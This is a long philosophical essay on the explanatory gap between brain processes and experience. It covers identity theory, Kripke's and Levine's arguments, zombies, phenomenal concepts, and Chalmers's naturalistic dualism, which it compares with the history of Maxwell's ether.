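Someone may accept that pain is C-fibre firing and still want to know why. In a well-known 1966 answer, Kim wrote that a correlation "cries out for an explanation", but that it is nonsense to ask why Cicero is Tully, since these are two names for one Roman. He said the same of asking why water is H2O or why pain is a certain brain state.

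Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, uses the example of Mark Twain, the pen name of Samuel Clemens. Someone who learns that they were the same man may ask why he had two names, or why nobody mentioned it before. But it would make no sense to ask why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens. Identities could not have been otherwise, so Papineau thinks there is nothing to explain.

He also argues that a derivation like the one for water would explain nothing that an identity accepted on ordinary evidence leaves unexplained. We don't need one to have a reason to believe an identity. Chemists knew that water expands when it freezes from observing it, not from analysing the concept, yet the fact that H2O also expands was good evidence that water is H2O. Nor do we need one to explain how pain or water behaves. If pain is C-fibre firing, and we know that injuries set off C-fibres and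 that this makes people pull away, then we know why pain makes people pull away, whether or not that is part of the concept of pain. He concludes that people feel a gap only because they can't quite believe that pain is a brain process.

"Water is H2O" may not be much like "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens", however. McGinn notes in *Against Identity Theories* that people don't usually reverse such sentences and say that H2O is water. He thinks this is because they are stating the nature of something they have already picked out. This usage is slight evidence, but the contrast seems real. "H2O" describes what water consists of, which chemists can use to explain why water is liquid at room temperature, while "Samuel Clemens" doesn't describe what Mark Twain was made of. Someone who hears that pain is C-fibre firing may reasonably expect a similar account of how that firing makes pain the way it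 is. Papineau can offer this for pain's causes and effects, but not for how it feels.

Kim later doubted that identities explain correlations at all. He argued that if pain is C-fibre firing, saying that the two always occur together just means that C-fibre firing occurs whenever it occurs. There is only one thing, so there is no correlation to explain, and the identity only lets us describe one fact in different words. Block replied that explanation depends on how people describe a fact. Someone can explain why a lattice forms without being able to explain why water freezes, even if these are one event.

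Morris (2011), in *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda*, objects to the view that identities can't be explained. If an identity is only the fact that a thing is itself, it can't be explained, but it can't explain anything either. If an identity can explain something because it connects two descriptions, then other identities can explain that identity in the same way. For example, Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens because Mark Twain is the man his parents named Samuel Langhorne, and that man is Samuel Clemens. Identities can also be necessary and still have explanations, because mathematicians explain necessary truths all the time.

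Morris admits that explanations of this kind are shallow, and he doesn't think they should trouble identity theorists, who might even welcome them. If it never made sense to ask why an identity holds, the fact that people can sensibly ask why C-fibre firing is pain would suggest that the two aren't identical. Morris seems right about this. His argument makes it harder for a reductionist to dismiss the question as nonsense, but it doesn't make the identity less likely to be true.

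### Earning an identity

In their replies to Chalmers's 1995 paper, Tom Clark and Valerie Hardcastle both held that experience is real and identical to certain physical processes. Clark called this an identity hypothesis. On this approach, scientists find that consciousness and some brain processes occur together, and the best hypothesis is that they are the same thing. Clark added that the explanatory gap appears only because people assume from the start that the two are distinct, for instance by asking how experience "arises from" the brain. Chalmers fairly answers that one can ask why certain physical systems are conscious without assuming that consciousness is distinct from physical processes.

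His main reply is that identities have to be justified. Biologists justified identifying the gene with DNA by showing that DNA does what a gene has to do. They did not need to add a "Genetic Identity Hypothesis" to what they knew about DNA. The same is true even of Mark Twain. If we know that a couple named their son Samuel Clemens, that he published *Huckleberry Finn* as Mark Twain, and that people now use both names because of him, we can work out that Twain was Clemens. Chalmers and Jackson imagine someone who grants all of this and still insists that there was never any Mark Twain, only Clemens using the name. They say that this person has already granted all that Twain's existence involves, and that any remaining disagreement is about words.

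Papineau thinks identities involving proper names obviously can't be derived like this, because he thinks names have no descriptive meaning. He may be right about their meaning, but the derivation uses facts about who used the names and for whom, and it is hard to see what else someone with all those facts would need to know.

Clark and Hardcastle added the identity between experience and a brain process to the physical facts rather than deriving it from them. Chalmers says that the only other truths scientists have to add in this way are fundamental laws, the ones they can't explain by deeper laws. He therefore thinks that a basic identity of this kind is a fundamental law under another name, and that its defenders want to explain what such a law would explain without admitting that they have added anything to the world.

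*Identités psychophysiques et inférence à la meilleure explication* raises a similar dilemma for anyone who infers identities from correlations. Either the correlations are trivial and there is nothing to explain, or the identities are brute facts, just like the dualist's laws. The paper suggests starting from mental causation instead.

Hardcastle appealed to Kripke to defend the type-B view of zombies. Chalmers thinks this misuses Kripke, who showed only that we shouldn't describe a world with XYZ in its rivers as one where water is XYZ, not that such a world is impossible. The type-B physicalist needs the stronger claim that no possible world matches what we conceive when we conceive of a zombie. Chalmers thinks this would be a new kind of necessity, for which the water case is no precedent.

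Chalmers is right that an identity and a law would be equally basic in explanations. They would also have to be equally detailed, since the dualist needs laws linking brain processes to warmth, itching and the smell of coffee, and the identity theorist needs an identity for each. But they are different claims. If pain is C-fibre firing, pain moves the hand from the stove, whereas if a law merely links the two, the firing may move the hand without the pain having any effect. Chalmers and Jackson grant that the two views differ about what exists, and say only that they have the same explanatory structure.

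How much reductionists still have to show therefore depends on who is right about water. If Chalmers and Jackson are, reductionists have to show that the physical facts imply the facts about experience, most likely by defending a functional analysis of experience, or else accept a link that they can't explain. If Block and Stalnaker are right, reductionists can do without the analysis, but they need a detailed match between experiences and brain processes and a reason to posit one thing rather than two joined by a law. Papineau asks for the least, since he thinks that nothing remains to be explained once the identity is established. To establish it, he relies on observed matches and also on causal closure, a premise that chemists did not need for water. He argues that pain must be physical because it makes people move their hands.

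## Pain and nerve firing: does a gap in explanation count against physicalism?

The first identity theorists had modest reasons for saying that experiences are brain processes. In *Is consciousness a brain process*, Place compared the claim that consciousness is a process in the brain with the claim that lightning is a motion of electric charges, and he thought both were reasonable scientific hypotheses. He also suggested testing whether a scientist and an ordinary observer are observing the same thing by asking whether the scientist's observations help to explain the ordinary observer's. For example, a physicist who measures a discharge between a cloud and a hill can explain why a walker on the hill saw a flash.

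In *Sensations and brain processes*, Smart (1959) relied on Occam's razor, the advice not to suppose more things than we need. Scientists were coming to see organisms as physical and chemical mechanisms, and Smart expected them to explain human behaviour in the same way. Consciousness seemed to be the one exception, but he saw no good reason to accept that it was one.

The identity theorists' stock example, that pain is the firing of C-fibres, is false if taken literally. C-fibres run from the skin and other organs to the spinal cord, and other nerves carry the signal on to the brain. If a man with a severed spinal cord burns his foot, the C-fibres in the foot fire but he feels nothing. Some people feel burning pain in a foot that was amputated years ago. Kripke, whose argument made the example famous, admitted that he knew "virtually nothing about C-fibers". Lecturers treat "C-fibres" as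 a placeholder for a more realistic candidate, as in MIT OpenCourseWare's *the identity theory, contd* (2011), because the arguments would be the same if any other process replaced C-fibre firing.

### Kripke on heat and pain

Early identity theorists often said that a brain state only happens to be a pain, as Benjamin Franklin only happened to be the inventor of bifocals. Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, replied that Franklin could have existed without inventing anything, so by the same reasoning the pain someone has now could have existed without being a pain. He found this absurd, and most people would agree with him about a toothache. David Lewis was willing to accept something like it, because he thought a state's typical causes and effects make it a pain.

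If so, an identity theorist has to say that pain and C-fibre firing could never occur without each other, and then explain why it seems that they could. Physicists can explain why heat and molecular motion seem separable. Someone who thinks he is imagining heat without molecular motion is really imagining something else that causes the same sensation of warmth. Someone who thinks he is imagining molecular motion without heat is really imagining creatures who don't feel warm near a fire. Both situations are possible, but neither separates heat from molecular motion.

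The explanation that works for heat does not work for pain. We detect the motion of molecules through a sensation of heat, which can vary while the heat stays the same, but we do not feel pain through a further sensation. Whatever feels like pain is pain, so if we imagine something other than C-fibre firing that feels exactly like pain, we have imagined pain. If we imagine C-fibres firing in someone who feels no pain, we have imagined that she isn't in pain.

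Kripke also put this as a story about God creating the world. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving. Making heat feel hot is a further task, since it requires creatures with the right senses. But once God has made creatures whose C-fibres fire, it seems He still has to make them feel this as pain, rather than as a tickle or nothing. If so, pain is not C-fibre firing.

Kripke argued that the usual analogies fail, but conceded that physicalists might have another answer. Some philosophers doubt that the analogy with heat fails. *Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* defends the view that the heat and pain identities are alike, and attributes the apparent difference to confusing formulations. Illusionists can reject the premise that whatever feels like pain is pain. Type-B physicalists usually accept it, so they need another explanation of why the identity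 seems as if it could have been false.

### Levine's weaker conclusion

In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine started from the same intuition without rejecting the identity of pain with C-fibre firing. He pointed out that a physicalist can insist that the identity is necessary, since Kripke himself had argued that a necessary truth can look as if it might have been false. But Levine thought the intuition should still bother physicalists, because it shows that the identity leaves something unexplained.

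The discovery that heat is the motion of molecules explains how heat makes mercury expand and gases rise, and people's earlier notion of heat included nothing else that needed explaining. The discovery that pain is C-fibre firing would likewise explain how a pinprick makes someone pull her hand away, but not why pain feels the way it does. The same goes for colour. Looking at a ripe McIntosh apple and looking at a cucumber involve different processes in the eye and brain, but a description of those processes doesn't explain why each goes with one experience rather than the other, and it is just as easy to imagine the experiences swapped.

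Levine then asked why anyone should expect an explanation here, since physicists accept a gravitational constant that they measure but, as far as he knew, cannot derive from anything more basic. He answered that we expect some unexplained facts at the bottom of physics, but experience occurs only in highly organized things such as animals. If physicalism is true, it would be odd for a basic, unexplained fact to appear there for the first time. This is a serious difficulty for physicalists who treat the identities as brute facts. Papineau would reply that no identity needs an explanation, wherever it occurs.

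Levine's other argument is harder to answer in that way. Suppose we meet aliens whose nervous systems run on hydraulics, an example he took from Lewis. When they are injured, valves called D-valves open, and the aliens behave just as people in pain do. Pain might be C-fibre firing, or it might be either C-fibre firing or D-valve opening. Both hypotheses fit everything we could observe about human beings, but only the second implies that the aliens are in pain. If we knew what it is about C-fibre firing that makes it feel as it does, we could check whether the valves have the same feature. Since we don't, one of the hypotheses might be true and we would have no way to find out which.

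Sydney Shoemaker proposed a rule to settle such cases. In human beings, C-fibre firing alone explains the effects of pain, so we should not count the valves. Levine replied that this assumes that the effects of pain determine how it feels, which is the point in dispute. A physicalist could also say, as Papineau does about the octopus, that the question has no answer because the concept of pain is too vague to apply clearly to such different creatures. That avoids the difficulty, but it implies that no fact settles whether an injured alien is in pain.

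Levine did not claim to have shown that physicalism is false, but he thought physicalists could escape his problem only by denying or dissolving the intuition. That would bring them closer to eliminating felt qualities than many of them wanted. According to Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, he has since moved towards strong emergentism, roughly the view that experience is something new that appears in certain complex systems and isn't explained by the physical facts about their parts.

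### How to get from a gap to dualism

Someone who says there is an explanatory gap may mean that nobody has yet explained why brain processes feel like anything, or that nobody could explain it. Neither is the same as saying that physicalism is false.

Nobody has explained experience, but that does not show that nobody could. Neuroscience is young, and Patricia Churchland is right that people are bad at guessing which problems will prove hard. To show that an explanation is impossible, a critic needs a premise about what physical explanations can do, such as Chalmers's claim that they explain only structure and function. The critic must also say for whom it is impossible, since McGinn thinks there may be a perfectly natural explanation that human minds are not built to grasp. If so, people would never close the gap, but the reason would be a limit on human understanding rather than anything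 strange about pain.

A critic who wants to refute physicalism has to claim that even an ideal reasoner who knew every physical fact could not work out that anyone is in pain, and that such a reasoner could work out everything if physicalism were true. Type-B physicalists accept the first claim and reject the second. *Reductive explanation and the ‘explanatory gap’* lists Jackson (in 1982) and Chalmers among those who think the gap supports some form of dualism, and Levine, McGinn and Scott Sturgeon among those who accept a gap but deny that dualism follows.

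Zombies are meant to supply the missing link. Balog, in *The Rise and Fall of the Mind-Body Problem*, gives the argument roughly as follows:

1. It is conceivable that all the physical facts are as they are and that nobody has any experience.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.

If "conceivable" means only that nobody has yet found a contradiction, then conceivable things are often impossible. For example, in 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a prime number, and mathematicians took more than two hundred years to prove that it is not. Chalmers therefore means what would remain conceivable after ideal reflection. He also prefers to require that we can form a clear and distinct conception of the situation, not just fail to rule it out.

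Balog points out that if all three steps are right, anyone can know by reasoning alone that a purely physical thing could never feel pain. Yet there seems to be no contradiction in the idea of a purely physical animal with a toothache. Frankish and others have turned this into an argument against the second step. If we can conceive of beings whose physical makeup alone makes them conscious, then by that step they are possible, and a zombie with the same makeup is impossible. But the second step also makes that zombie possible, since we can conceive of it. Defenders can answer that we don't conceive of the purely physical animal clearly enough, but it is hard to see why we conceive of zombies any more clearly. Balog does not rest her case on this argument, and prefers to explain why conceivability would mislead us about experience in particular.

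### A creature that would find a gap

Her explanation is a version of what Daniel Stoljar named the phenomenal concept strategy, whose best-known source is a 1990 paper by Brian Loar. Philosophers who use the strategy attribute the gap to some special feature of phenomenal concepts, the concepts people use to think about experience. They argue that anyone whose concepts had this feature would find an explanatory gap, and that a purely physical creature could have such concepts.

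Loar compared phenomenal concepts to a hiker's concept of a kind of cactus, which she can recognise as "one of those" without knowing any botany. A botanist's concept might refer to the same kind, but the hiker could not work this out by thinking about her own concept.

Papineau and Balog have defended a different version, on which the concept contains an example of what it refers to. Similarly, when we write that "cat" has three letters, we refer to the word by displaying it between quotation marks. On this version, when a person attends to her pain and thinks about it, her thought has the form "that state: ___", and the pain itself fills the blank.

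Suppose Ruth is a purely physical creature with concepts like this. When she burns her hand, her brain enters a state that neuroscientists call N. She can think about N as they do, as a pattern of firing in certain cells. She can also think about N by using the state itself to fill the blank. That thought refers to N because it contains N, and it does not describe N as a state of nerves or as anything else.

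If Ruth had a complete textbook of neuroscience, with some geography added, she could work out which liquid is water, because she thinks of water as the liquid in rivers. But she thinks of her pain without any description she could look up, so she can't deduce from the textbook that *this* is N. She can suppose without contradiction that another creature has N but not *this*, so she finds zombies conceivable. If she had never felt pain before, her first burn would give her a way of thinking about pain that she could not have had earlier, much as seeing a tomato does for Mary.

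If Ruth is possible, being able to conceive of zombies does not show that people are more than physical. Balog grants, for the sake of argument, that conceivability is a good guide to possibility everywhere else. She thinks it fails for pain because reflection alone can connect the concept of water, but not the concept of pain, with a physical description.

People also think about pains they don't have. Shea, in *Using Phenomenal Concepts to Explain Away The Intuition of Contingency*, gives the example of someone who correctly thinks that she is not now seeing or imagining anything red. Her thought can't contain an experience of red. Balog answers that such thoughts depend on thoughts people have during an experience, which do contain the experience. This seems reasonable, though Balog would have to explain how the concept stays the same when the experience is gone.

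### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, called this strategy perhaps the most attractive one for a physicalist, but argued that no version of it can work. For any special feature a physicalist ascribes to our concepts, we can ask whether zombies could conceivably lack it.

Suppose we can conceive of zombies who lack the concepts that are meant to explain the gap. For example, a philosopher may say that our concepts put us in direct touch with the nature of pain, and we can easily conceive of zombies whose concepts do not. In that case the physical facts don't explain why we have such concepts, for the same reason that they don't explain why we have experiences, and the physicalist has replaced one explanatory gap with another.

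If zombies must instead have the feature, because the physical facts plainly guarantee it, then the feature does not explain what we know about experience, since zombies don't know it. Chalmers imagines Zombie Mary leaving her black-and-white room. She can now sort red things from green ones by sight and think "I am in this state now", but she has no experience of red, so she has nothing more to find out. The original Mary does find out something more, so the feature she shares with Zombie Mary can't explain it.

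Ruth seems to be caught by this second problem. Chalmers asks us to consider a thought like hers as an engineer would, without assuming that anyone is conscious. If the engineer replaced N with another state that had the same causes and effects, nothing in the design suggests that Ruth would know anything different. Her thought contains N, but that doesn't show that she knows what N is like. Chalmers concedes that she may well know this if we say from the start that N is a felt pain, but then we have assumed what we wanted to explain.

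A physicalist can reply that Mary's discovery is no greater than Zombie Mary's. Perhaps both learn only that they are in *this* state, just as a traveller who knows the whole train timetable may still have to learn what time it is. Chalmers has a good answer. The traveller's ignorance comes from his own position, so another person who knew all the facts would not be missing anything about him. But a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact would also not know what Mary's experience is like, so Mary's ignorance does not come from her position.

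Zombies may know more than Chalmers allows. Balog once argued that when a zombie says "I am conscious", it refers to one of its brain states and speaks truly. Chalmers replies by imagining two zombies arguing. One says that they are conscious only in the sense of having certain functions, and the other insists that they are conscious in some further sense. The first zombie seems right, whereas in our world most people would side with the second. Chalmers grants that we might be able to imagine beings that know some substitute for experience as well as we know experience, but says that these are not the zombies we imagine. This is fair, because the word "zombie" was meant for beings with no inner life.

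The best reply is to question how much the strategy has to explain. Chalmers counts the truth of a person's beliefs as part of what needs explaining. A zombie has no pain by definition, so if it believes that it is in pain in our sense, it is wrong, whatever its concepts are like. On his terms, then, a physicalist can't explain why our beliefs about pain are true without explaining why we are in pain. Type-B physicalists have already admitted that they can't do this in the way Chalmers wants. They offered instead to explain why a person couldn't deduce facts about her pain from facts about her nerves even if the two were the same facts.

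Chalmers thinks this more modest aim is not enough. The dualist's argument starts from what Mary *knows*, and the modest version explains only why she can't deduce her beliefs about experience from her beliefs about the brain. But Ruth's new belief about N is also true, since N occurs in her when she thinks about it. So there can be truths about a purely physical creature that it could not have deduced, in those terms, from a complete physical description. This is a counterexample to the dualist's premise that a gap in explanation implies a difference in the things themselves. To rescue the premise, the dualist has to say that Mary's knowledge is richer than Ruth's because feeling a pain reveals something of its nature.

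The dispute then depends on whether feeling a pain reveals something of its nature, which the strategy does not settle. Balog thinks that feeling a pain does reveal this, and that the quotational account explains how, because a person who thinks about her pain in this way is in pain while she thinks. Levine has objected that a state can be physically present in a thought without being present to the thinker. Balog's account is consistent, but it explains what Mary learns only if brain states like N are felt, which physicalists hold and dualists deny. A physicalist can therefore use it to show that he isn't contradicting himself, but not to persuade a dualist.

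Balog thinks neither side wins the argument. If physicists can in principle explain every movement of a body, physicalists and most dualists will expect the same brain activity to go with the same experiences, and no experiment could decide between them. She also suggests that physicalism and dualism may both be true, as two ways of describing one reality. That is hard to accept as it stands, because dualists say that experience is both non-physical and basic, which physicalists deny.

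### Papineau's hidden dualists

Papineau has helped to develop the strategy, but he doesn't think it explains the feeling of a gap. Identities involving proper names don't produce that feeling, although he thinks they can't be deduced from physics either. He thinks people, including physicalists, feel a gap because they don't really believe that pain is a brain process.

Papineau's evidence comes partly from how physicalists talk. They often write that the brain "generates" consciousness or "gives rise to" it. A fire gives rise to smoke, which is something different from the fire, but nobody says that H2O gives rise to water. He also argues that someone who knows that Cicero was Tully would not understand a request to imagine a world with Cicero but no Tully. A physicalist asked to imagine C-fibre firing without pain has no trouble, at least at first. Papineau concludes that physicalists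 still half think of pain and C-fibre firing as two things, and are asking how one produces the other.

This seems right about many physicalists but is less convincing as a complete account of the gap. A physicalist with no trace of dualism who met the aliens with hydraulic nerves would still want to know whether opening D-valves hurts, and reminding her that pain is C-fibre firing would not help.

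Papineau does not think the intuition is evidence for dualism. Most dualists today accept that physical causes are enough to account for everything people do, and he argues that they should therefore say experiences have no physical effects. If so, experiences do not make people believe in dualism, and people would believe in it just as firmly if it were false. He compares the intuition to the feeling that the ground beneath us is still, which continues after we learn that the earth moves. This argument will not persuade dualists who think experiences affect the brain.

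He is less sure where the intuition comes from. Culture and religion may be the source, but he suspects that it goes deeper. For many years he blamed what he calls the antipathetic fallacy. People who think about seeing red often see or imagine red at the same time, but they do not when they think about activity in the visual cortex. The second thought seems to leave out the experience, so they conclude that it must be about something else. This is a mistake, because a thought can be about an experience without including one.

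Pär Sundström objected that the same mistake should then occur in other cases. "The experience of seeing red is John's most noticeable experience at the moment" also has a vivid half and a plain half, but nobody feels that the two must be different. Papineau answers that people may quietly imagine red for both halves. Shea adds that psychology experiments suggest thinking about ordinary things often involves something like perceiving them. For instance, prompting people to use one of their senses changes how quickly and accurately they confirm that leaves rustle. So a difference in vividness does not set thoughts about experience apart from other thoughts.

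Shea suggests a more ordinary explanation, with an example from the history of the gene. In 1916 the geneticist William Bateson wrote that it was "inconceivable" that particles of chromatin, the material of chromosomes, could have the powers that genes must have. Shea thinks this was partly because Bateson disliked working with microscopes. Bateson knew about chromosomes from their chemistry and about heredity from his breeding experiments, but he had no good way to follow chromosomes through the cell and see that they carried heredity.

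Shea argues that people are in a similar position with their own experiences. Someone who hears a cat miaow can watch it, stroke it, and learn that the thing that miaows also purrs. But when she notices that she is having an experience of red, she can't track that state in her brain to see what else is true of it. So she never gets the evidence that normally convinces people that two things are one. Shea's hypothesis predicts that someone who could watch the relevant activity in her own brain during the experience might lose the intuition, which makes it easier to test than most ideas in this debate. A critic will say that biologists answered Bateson's doubts by finding out how the material works, and that someone watching her own brain would still only be seeing how something works.

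### Linda and the black cat

Kammerer, also a physicalist, thinks Papineau and others are wrong to blame the intuition on a fallacy. In *Does the explanatory gap really arise from a fallacy?* he compares it with two other kinds of error.

In an experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People make the mistake quickly, but when they think it over they can see the right answer and why it is right, even if they still feel drawn to the wrong one.

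Kammerer's other case is Anne, who has been told, truly, that a room contains only a white chair. She goes in, hallucinates a black cat on the chair, and concludes that what she was told is false. Her reasoning is good, but she mistakenly believes that the cat is there. The more she thinks about it, the surer she is that a room with a cat in it does not contain only a chair. She can reach this conclusion in several ways, such as from the cat's colour or from the fact that cats aren't chairs. She can't make sense of how the room could contain a black cat and also contain only a white chair.

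The intuition that experience isn't physical seems more like Anne's conclusion. It gets stronger when people attend carefully to an experience, and they can reach it by several arguments. They not only find the identity unlikely but also have trouble understanding how it could be true. So Kammerer suggests that the reasoning is good and that the error comes earlier, when introspection presents people with states that they are not in.

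The contrast is not as sharp as he suggests, because some fallacies do survive careful thought. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins two times out of three. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant explained this in 1990, thousands of readers, including some mathematicians, wrote to tell her she was wrong. Many had thought hard and still could not see how she could be right. But anyone can be shown the right answer by going through the three places where the car might be, and physicalists have found nothing comparable that makes zombies look absurd. Kammerer's comparison is therefore some evidence against Papineau's diagnosis, though not strong.

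A physicalist who adopts his diagnosis to escape the gap has to become an illusionist and explain how people come to represent felt qualities that nothing has. Anne can easily understand that there might be no cat, but he admits that people find it about as hard to understand how their experiences could be illusory as how they could be physical.

### What each reply costs

If Papineau's reply worked, it would leave physicalists the least to explain, only a stubborn habit of thought. But people who have given up that habit still face Levine's question about the aliens, unless they accept that it has no answer. Physicalists who say that our concepts put us in direct touch with the nature of pain have to accept a second thing they cannot explain. Chalmers considers this their most reasonable option because it does not refute physicalism, but it gives them no new reason to be physicalists.

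The reply with the fewest drawbacks is to admit that nobody can deduce how pain feels from facts about nerves, deny that this makes pain something more than physical, and use Ruth to show how both could be true. Physicalists can then accept that toothaches are real without claiming to have explained them. But they give up hope of explaining pain as biologists explained the gene, and they need some other reason to believe that pain is nerve firing. Smart offered simplicity, and most physicalists now rely on the argument that pain makes people move.

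## Electromagnetism: adding experience to the basic features of the world

Critics of reductionism often cite the history of electromagnetism. Nineteenth-century physicists tried to explain electricity and magnetism by the motions of the ether, a hidden medium thought to fill all space. Their successors took electric charge and the electromagnetic field as basic. Chalmers suggests taking experience as basic too. Dualists could then accept that nobody can deduce pain from nerve firing, but they would have to say what, if anything, pain does.

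### Maxwell's idle wheels

In 1861 and 1862 Maxwell published a detailed mechanical model of the ether, in which space is full of tiny cells of fluid that spin around the lines of any magnetic field. A spinning cell bulges at the middle and shortens along its axis, as the earth does, so a bundle of them pulls lengthwise and pushes sideways. This would explain why opposite magnetic poles attract.

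But neighbouring cells spin in the same direction, so where two touch, their surfaces move in opposite directions. Engineers who want two wheels to turn the same way put an "idle" wheel between them. According to a history of the ether reproduced by Superphysics, Maxwell borrowed this device and put a layer of small particles between the cells. The particles turn on the spot when the cells on both sides spin equally fast, but move along when one side spins faster. Maxwell took this movement to be an electric current.

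The model also led Maxwell to add a term to Ampère's law, which relates currents to magnetic fields. With this term, a changing electric field produces a magnetic field even where no current flows. *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies* describes how he first argued, partly on mechanical grounds, that part of the medium must be elastic. An elastic medium can also carry waves, which is how Maxwell first arrived at the speed that led him to identify light with electromagnetic waves.

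Maxwell admitted that the rolling particles were awkward and did not claim that they existed. In 1865 he published the theory again, keeping the equations but dropping the mechanical model. Nobody could check the details of such a mechanism, and he later wrote that the problem of finding one "always admits of an infinite number of solutions". George FitzGerald represented the ether with wheels and rubber bands, but according to The Victorian Web he meant this as an illustration, not an explanation.

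Physicists kept believing in some kind of ether for decades. It had to be stiff enough to carry light waves, yet planets had to pass through it without slowing down. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the earth's motion through it, and in 1905 Albert Einstein explained the behaviour of light and moving charges without it. Physics students now learn that electrons have a certain charge and that fields obey Maxwell's equations, and their teachers don't offer an underlying mechanism.

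### Experience alongside mass and charge

Chalmers says that Maxwell and others added charge and electromagnetic forces to the basic components of physics. This gives Maxwell too much credit, since he still believed in an ether, but physics did come to treat charge and electromagnetic forces as basic. Chalmers proposes adding experience to the basic features of the world, alongside mass, charge and space-time. Basic features come with basic laws, so there would be laws linking particular physical processes to particular experiences. He calls the view naturalistic dualism. It is dualism because experience is something more than the physical, and naturalistic because it involves no souls or miracles, only more laws of nature.

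One law he suggests is that two systems with the same detailed functional organization have the same kinds of experience, whatever their material. If so, surgeons could replace a woman's neurons one by one with chips that did the same jobs, and her experiences would not change.

Such laws would not explain why there is any experience at all. Chalmers accepts this, but points out that physicists don't explain why there is any matter either, and nobody counts this against their theories.

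Chalmers expects the laws to be simple, as in physics. Smart thought this unlikely, because laws about sensations would have to mention enormously complicated arrangements of neurons. He called sensations, on the dualist's view, "nomological danglers", meaning that they hang from the rest of nature by special laws and explain nothing further. Gertler's *Dualism* quotes his complaint that these laws have "a queer 'smell' to them". Chalmers can answer that the laws might connect experience with something simpler than a brain, such as information. He then has to take seriously the idea that very simple things, perhaps even thermostats, have some faint experience, which many people will find harder to believe than complicated laws.

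### What charge does

Physicists accepted charge because it affects what they measure. If two charged balls hang side by side on threads, they swing apart or together. A physicist who knew their masses but nothing about charge would expect them to hang almost straight down. Charles Coulomb measured such forces in 1785 and found that doubling the distance between two charges cuts the force to a quarter.

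Chalmers's laws are different, because he thinks the laws of physics form a closed system that his laws would only supplement. Someone who left his laws out could still predict every movement of every body, including what people say about their toothaches. Chalmers admits that theories of experience will always be partly speculative, because other people can't conclusively test them. He wants the laws because he considers experience a datum, and predictions about bodies leave it out.

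Electromagnetism shows that people can add to the list of basic things without giving up on science. The reason for adding experience has to come from elsewhere, mainly from arguments like those about Mary and zombies. Calling something basic also doesn't guarantee that it will stay basic. When physicists unified electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force in the 1960s, they came to treat electric charge as a combination of two more basic quantities.

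Chalmers doesn't mention another difference between this history and the problem of experience. Maxwell thought infinitely many mechanisms could produce the connections he wanted. He could leave the wheels out because the equations worked just as well without them, much as biologists can leave out the shadow gene. Chalmers argues nearly the opposite about experience, that no physical mechanism would ever be enough to explain it.

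### If pain does nothing

If physical causes account for every movement of a person's body, and pain is something more than those causes, then pain seems to have no effect on those movements. When a woman with toothache winces and phones the dentist, activity in her nerves would fully explain both. T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to a steam engine's whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without helping to drive it. This view is called epiphenomenalism. Papineau (1993) objects in *Philosophical Naturalism* that it conflicts with a great many ordinary beliefs. It implies, for example, that his conscious thirst isn't what makes him go to the fridge for a beer.

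Chalmers does not think this objection is fatal. We observe only that certain experiences regularly come before certain actions, and one thing can regularly come before another without causing it. A falling barometer comes before a storm, but a drop in air pressure causes both. Natural selection isn't an obstacle either, because it could favour certain brains while the laws supplied the experiences that go with them. Jackson, when he was an epiphenomenalist, compared this to the polar bear's coat. Evolution favoured a warm coat, and warm coats are heavy, although the weight doesn't help the bear survive.

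If the woman's pain isn't what makes her say that she is in pain, it is harder to explain how she knows that she is. Chalmers answers that the pain is part of her belief about it, so it doesn't have to cause the belief. A zombie might say the same words without having that belief. But people's reports match their experiences, as far as anyone can tell, and the epiphenomenalist can't say that the experiences produce the reports. Chalmers admits that the match then looks like a lucky coincidence. On the epiphenomenalist's view, the physical world would run just as it does whatever the laws about experience were, so those laws could have given the woman the taste of honey whenever she groaned and complained about her tooth. Chalmers suggests that the laws that make experiences match reports may be the most natural ones, but accepts that someone would have to show it.

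A dualist could instead deny that physical causes account for everything. In the standard formulation of quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of two positions until a measurement leaves it in one of them. Physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement, but they all agree that observation by a conscious person does, so perhaps consciousness causes the change. Chalmers doesn't endorse this idea, but he finds it odd that philosophers reject it as bad physics while many physicists reject it for being dualist.

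The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) replies that even if some events are random, earlier physical conditions fix their chances, so a separate mind could affect them only by changing those chances. This is a good reply to the view that randomness by itself leaves room for the mind, but a weaker one to Chalmers's suggestion that consciousness affects some later measurements by an amount too small to detect when he wrote. But that suggestion may not give dualists what they want. To make the woman more likely to phone the dentist, her pain would have to shift the probabilities in a particular direction, and Chalmers thinks this would conflict with quantum mechanics.

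### Experience as the inner nature of matter

Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) suggests a third answer. Physicists describe mass by what it does, such as making a thing harder to accelerate, but not by what it is like in itself. Similarly, the rules of chess specify how a bishop moves, but not whether it is wood or ivory. Perhaps the inner nature of matter is experience, or something simpler from which experience arises. Pain would then have a role in moving the woman's hand to the phone, because it would belong to the inner nature of the things that move it. The laws of physics could stay as they are.

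Philosophers call this view Russellian monism, and Chalmers finds it promising. Its first difficulty is what he calls the combination problem. An electron presumably doesn't have experiences like a toothache, so defenders of the view have to explain how vast numbers of tiny experiences, or their ingredients, add up to a single experience like that. Papineau, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, finds this no less mysterious than how unconscious parts make up a conscious whole.

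He also doubts that the view lets pain affect what people do. Russellian monists usually explain why zombies seem possible by saying that something without experience could have filled the same role in physics. But a creature made of that instead would behave in exactly the same way, so the presence of experience seems to make no difference. A defender can reply that an oak waterwheel turns the millstone even though an iron one would have turned it equally well. That seems right, so pain can still be a cause. But most people think the woman phones the dentist because of how the pain *feels*, and on this view something that didn't feel like anything could have made her call too.

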